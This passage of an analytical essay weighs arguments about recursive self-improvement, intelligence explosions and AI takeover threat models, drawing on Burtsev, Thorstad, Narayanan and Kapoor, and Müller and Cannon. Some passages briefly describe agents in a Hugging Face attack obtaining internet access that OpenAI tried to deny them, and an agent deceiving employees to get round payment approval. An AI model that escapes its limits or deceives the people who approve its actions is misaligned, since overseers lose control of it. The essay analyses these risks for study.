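Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how much harder the next gain becomes. If a gain would raise productivity by 3 percent, half of that benefit survives, and the next gain becomes 2 percent harder, R is 0.75 and the effect dies away. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews so that 80 percent of the benefit survives, R is 1.2 and the effect builds up. No model has to reach a particular level of intelligence for this to happen.

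In Burtsev's basic model, more money and chips can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change of pace. It can fall below 1 again as research gets harder, so an acceleration may be temporary.

In Burtsev's model, an industry can also cross the boundary when no single laboratory does. Suppose each gain at one laboratory leads to 0.7 of a gain there and 0.4 of a gain at a rival that copies or builds on it, and the same is true of the rival's gains. Each gain then leads to less than 1 further gain at its own laboratory, but 1.1 across the two. Acceleration here depends on ideas spreading, which makes it harder for one project to get far ahead, so an intelligence explosion could happen without giving anyone Bostrom's decisive advantage.

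### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that rapid growth would follow. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and increases 1,000-fold within 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. Past trends don't provide it, because rapid growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026.

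The evidence a threat model needs depends on how much it claims. A model that requires AI to become somewhat better than the best human hackers makes a much less extraordinary claim than one that requires machines to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice.

Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip research also became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad says this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so using machines as researchers won't remove it.

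He is right that the difficulty remains, but the models already include it, as σ in Burtsev's model and as the weak first term in Cunningham and colleagues' model. In both, the outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Chips kept improving despite the 18-fold fall because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. If AI could supply that effort cheaply, progress might continue for a while, or even accelerate. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That may be far enough for a system to become dangerous at hacking.

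Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. An AI laboratory may write code much faster and still have to wait for chips to finish an experiment. Some companies may find ways around a bottleneck, for instance by running smaller experiments, but the supply of power and new chip factories can't grow overnight. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers might also achieve much less than their number suggests, because if they share the same chips, most of them will be waiting to run experiments.

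Thorstad adds that resources and the laws of physics limit growth. The best chips already have transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chalmers agrees that there must be limits but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near them. A limit far above the human level wouldn't prevent most of the harms in question.

Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in leading chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear growth in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

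The second example depends partly on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad also challenges defenders to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, but it covers mostly software tasks. Its growth also doesn't show that AI has been causing its own progress, because companies used rapidly growing amounts of computing power to achieve it.

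Thorstad also argues persuasively that Chalmers and Bostrom give little support for continued growth. Chalmers defends proportionality by arguing that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that the difference in ability may not have been small. Bostrom suggests that computers doubled in power every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improving them became easier. In fact the effort rose greatly, which suggests that improving them became harder.

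Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, a threat model has to explain three more things. The first is how AI would gain control while people and rival systems have time to respond. The second is how ordinary abilities such as hacking could cause an existential catastrophe. The third is why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a later generation that will know more. All three apply to Carlsmith's argument. Gradual disempowerment addresses the first, because in that model people hand over control themselves.

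### AI research done by AI in 2026

Anthropic has published the most striking figures. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before an early version of its coding agent came out, and that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

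These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise quickly while the pace of discovery barely changes. More code doesn't necessarily produce better algorithms, and people might have finished a project that Claude leads almost as fast without it. OpenAI's agents also did far better at some research tasks than at others, and the slow tasks limit the pace of the whole project.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on research itself. In their tentative calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. If the gains compound, a 14-point rise in a year would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 at 9 percent per point, or by about 7 at 15 percent.

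The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people can easily misjudge. A METR note by two of the paper's authors describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. But the estimate is more useful than a general argument about whether machines can improve themselves, because better data could show that it is wrong. The 9 percent figure seems to be rising. According to the note, the evidence for each possible bottleneck is less than overwhelming, and an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

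The index has kept rising at a steady rate, even as AI took over much of the coding at Anthropic. If feedback were already strong, we might expect the rise to speed up. In Burtsev's model, though, an amplifying loop can look like ordinary progress at first. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against a self-sustaining acceleration already under way, but much less against one that begins within a few years.

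### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, deny that AGI would be a turning point. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by contrasting AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had a clear milestone because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and the bomb changed the war and world politics almost at once. They expect no such milestone for AGI. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, so nobody could observe the moment AGI arrived, and its effects would come slowly.

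They find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. The first, which includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, is based on effects on the world. Such effects would matter if they happened, but a laboratory can't test for them by examining the AI system alone. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. The second kind requires a humanlike inner process, such as understanding causes. Researchers can't easily observe that, and AI may transform the world without it. The third and most common kind relies on behaviour in tests, but developers can build systems that do well on a benchmark but are of little use outside it.

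These flaws are good reasons not to base a law on AGI, but they don't rule out other milestones. For example, an agent gaining the ability to break out of most corporate networks would have immediate consequences, and testers could look for that ability directly.

#### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers. Companies have to design products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to other tasks.

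They apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, so secrets spread, and in 2025 Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. A lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades. This directly challenges the idea of decisive advantage, but it depends on slow growth, because a few months would matter a great deal if AI capabilities doubled every week.

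Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that a new model will soon put most people out of work. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, which only needs AI to spread through a few laboratories whose staff build the tools and want to use them. Anthropic took far less than decades to hand most of its coding to Claude. A harmful agent also does not have to wait for the economy to reorganise, since it can attack a server on the day it gains access.

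Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research has its own bottlenecks. Computation is expensive, some abilities may require slow interaction with the real world, and researchers tend to follow popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. But they concede that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might lead to unbounded speedups, so they think it is important to have early warning systems for it. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

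Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI as the turning point but allow that a different one might exist, so the disagreement is smaller than their essay's title suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help detect such a point, including how fast algorithms improve inside laboratories, how research spending is split between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. AI companies now hold most of this information.

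#### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that arguments about catastrophe confuse capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, with power, which is what its environment lets it change. For example, a model capable of writing excellent code gains power when someone gives it a password to a company's servers. They find the same confusion in Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", which begins with proving theorems and moves on to ordering materials and giving directions to people.

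Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes, because people design the environment it operates in. They think that companies will usually want to supervise AI, because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation can strengthen this incentive. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people can't stay in control.

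### Whether people decide how much power AI gets

The distinction is sound, and it identifies a protection that people often overlook when they discuss superintelligence. An agent with no password and no network connection can't corrupt a supplier's records, even if it could easily find the flaw that would let it in. But an agent can also gain power that nobody chose to give it.

Hacking is the clearest exception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. People still designed the environment, but they didn't know everything it allowed the agents to do.

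An agent without permission to make payments can similarly try to persuade an employee who has it to make one. A company can require a second person to approve every large payment, which helps as long as the agent can't deceive both people. How well each of these protections works depends on how capable the agent is relative to the people and systems that guard against it.

Competition can also lead people to grant power they would rather withhold. Suppose each of ten companies independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a costly rule that a person must approve an agent's actions. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about whether the United States would prevent human-level AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it wouldn't, since prevention would make a foreign power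 more likely to get there first.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that security has always been a contest between attackers and defenders. Companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and governments can make the approval rule compulsory so that careful companies don't lose business. These are real options, but they require defenders to keep up with attackers, and setting an agent's permissions once doesn't ensure that they will.

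None of this shows that there is a single critical point. An agent might be able to get past 5 percent of companies' defences one year and 15 percent the next, without people suddenly losing control at any point. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AGI isn't a milestone, even though their claim that people can keep power separate from capability is too strong. A sudden loss of control would require capability to rise much faster than defences, which depends on how strong the feedback in AI research is.

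### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

A different objection is that the argument for a takeover by superintelligence is invalid even if its premises are true. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
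3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, is about general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If this reading is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

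Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout leads to a dilemma. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. It might then give up a goal that would require killing everyone, which casts doubt on the second premise. A purely instrumental system, such as a program that plays Go, wouldn't reconsider its goal, but it also has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

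Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system can consider an idea without adopting it. Suppose an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for judging the change is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal except in special cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy all its paperclips unless it changes.

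This argument shows how a system could be very good at reasoning and still keep a terrible goal. But it assumes that the system judges everything by one fixed goal, which people don't seem to do. It also doesn't rule out the view that some moral truths would motivate anyone who understood them. Häggström accepts that this possibility leaves some questions unsettled, but doesn't think it defeats the argument.

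A threat model can avoid the dispute over the word "intelligence" if it is restated as two claims, that a system might have particular abilities, such as planning and hacking, and that it might tend to use them in ways nobody wants. Neither claim uses the word, so its meaning can't shift partway through the argument. The Hugging Face attack also gives some evidence that recognising a limit is separate from respecting it, since some of the agents recognised a limit but didn't respect it.

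Anyone who relies on the restatement still has to show that the harmful combination is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for moving from the claim that an intelligent system could have hostile goals to the claim that it probably will. Orthogonality supports only the first claim. The second depends on how developers train their systems, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

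Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that this danger would come from superintelligence or a singularity.
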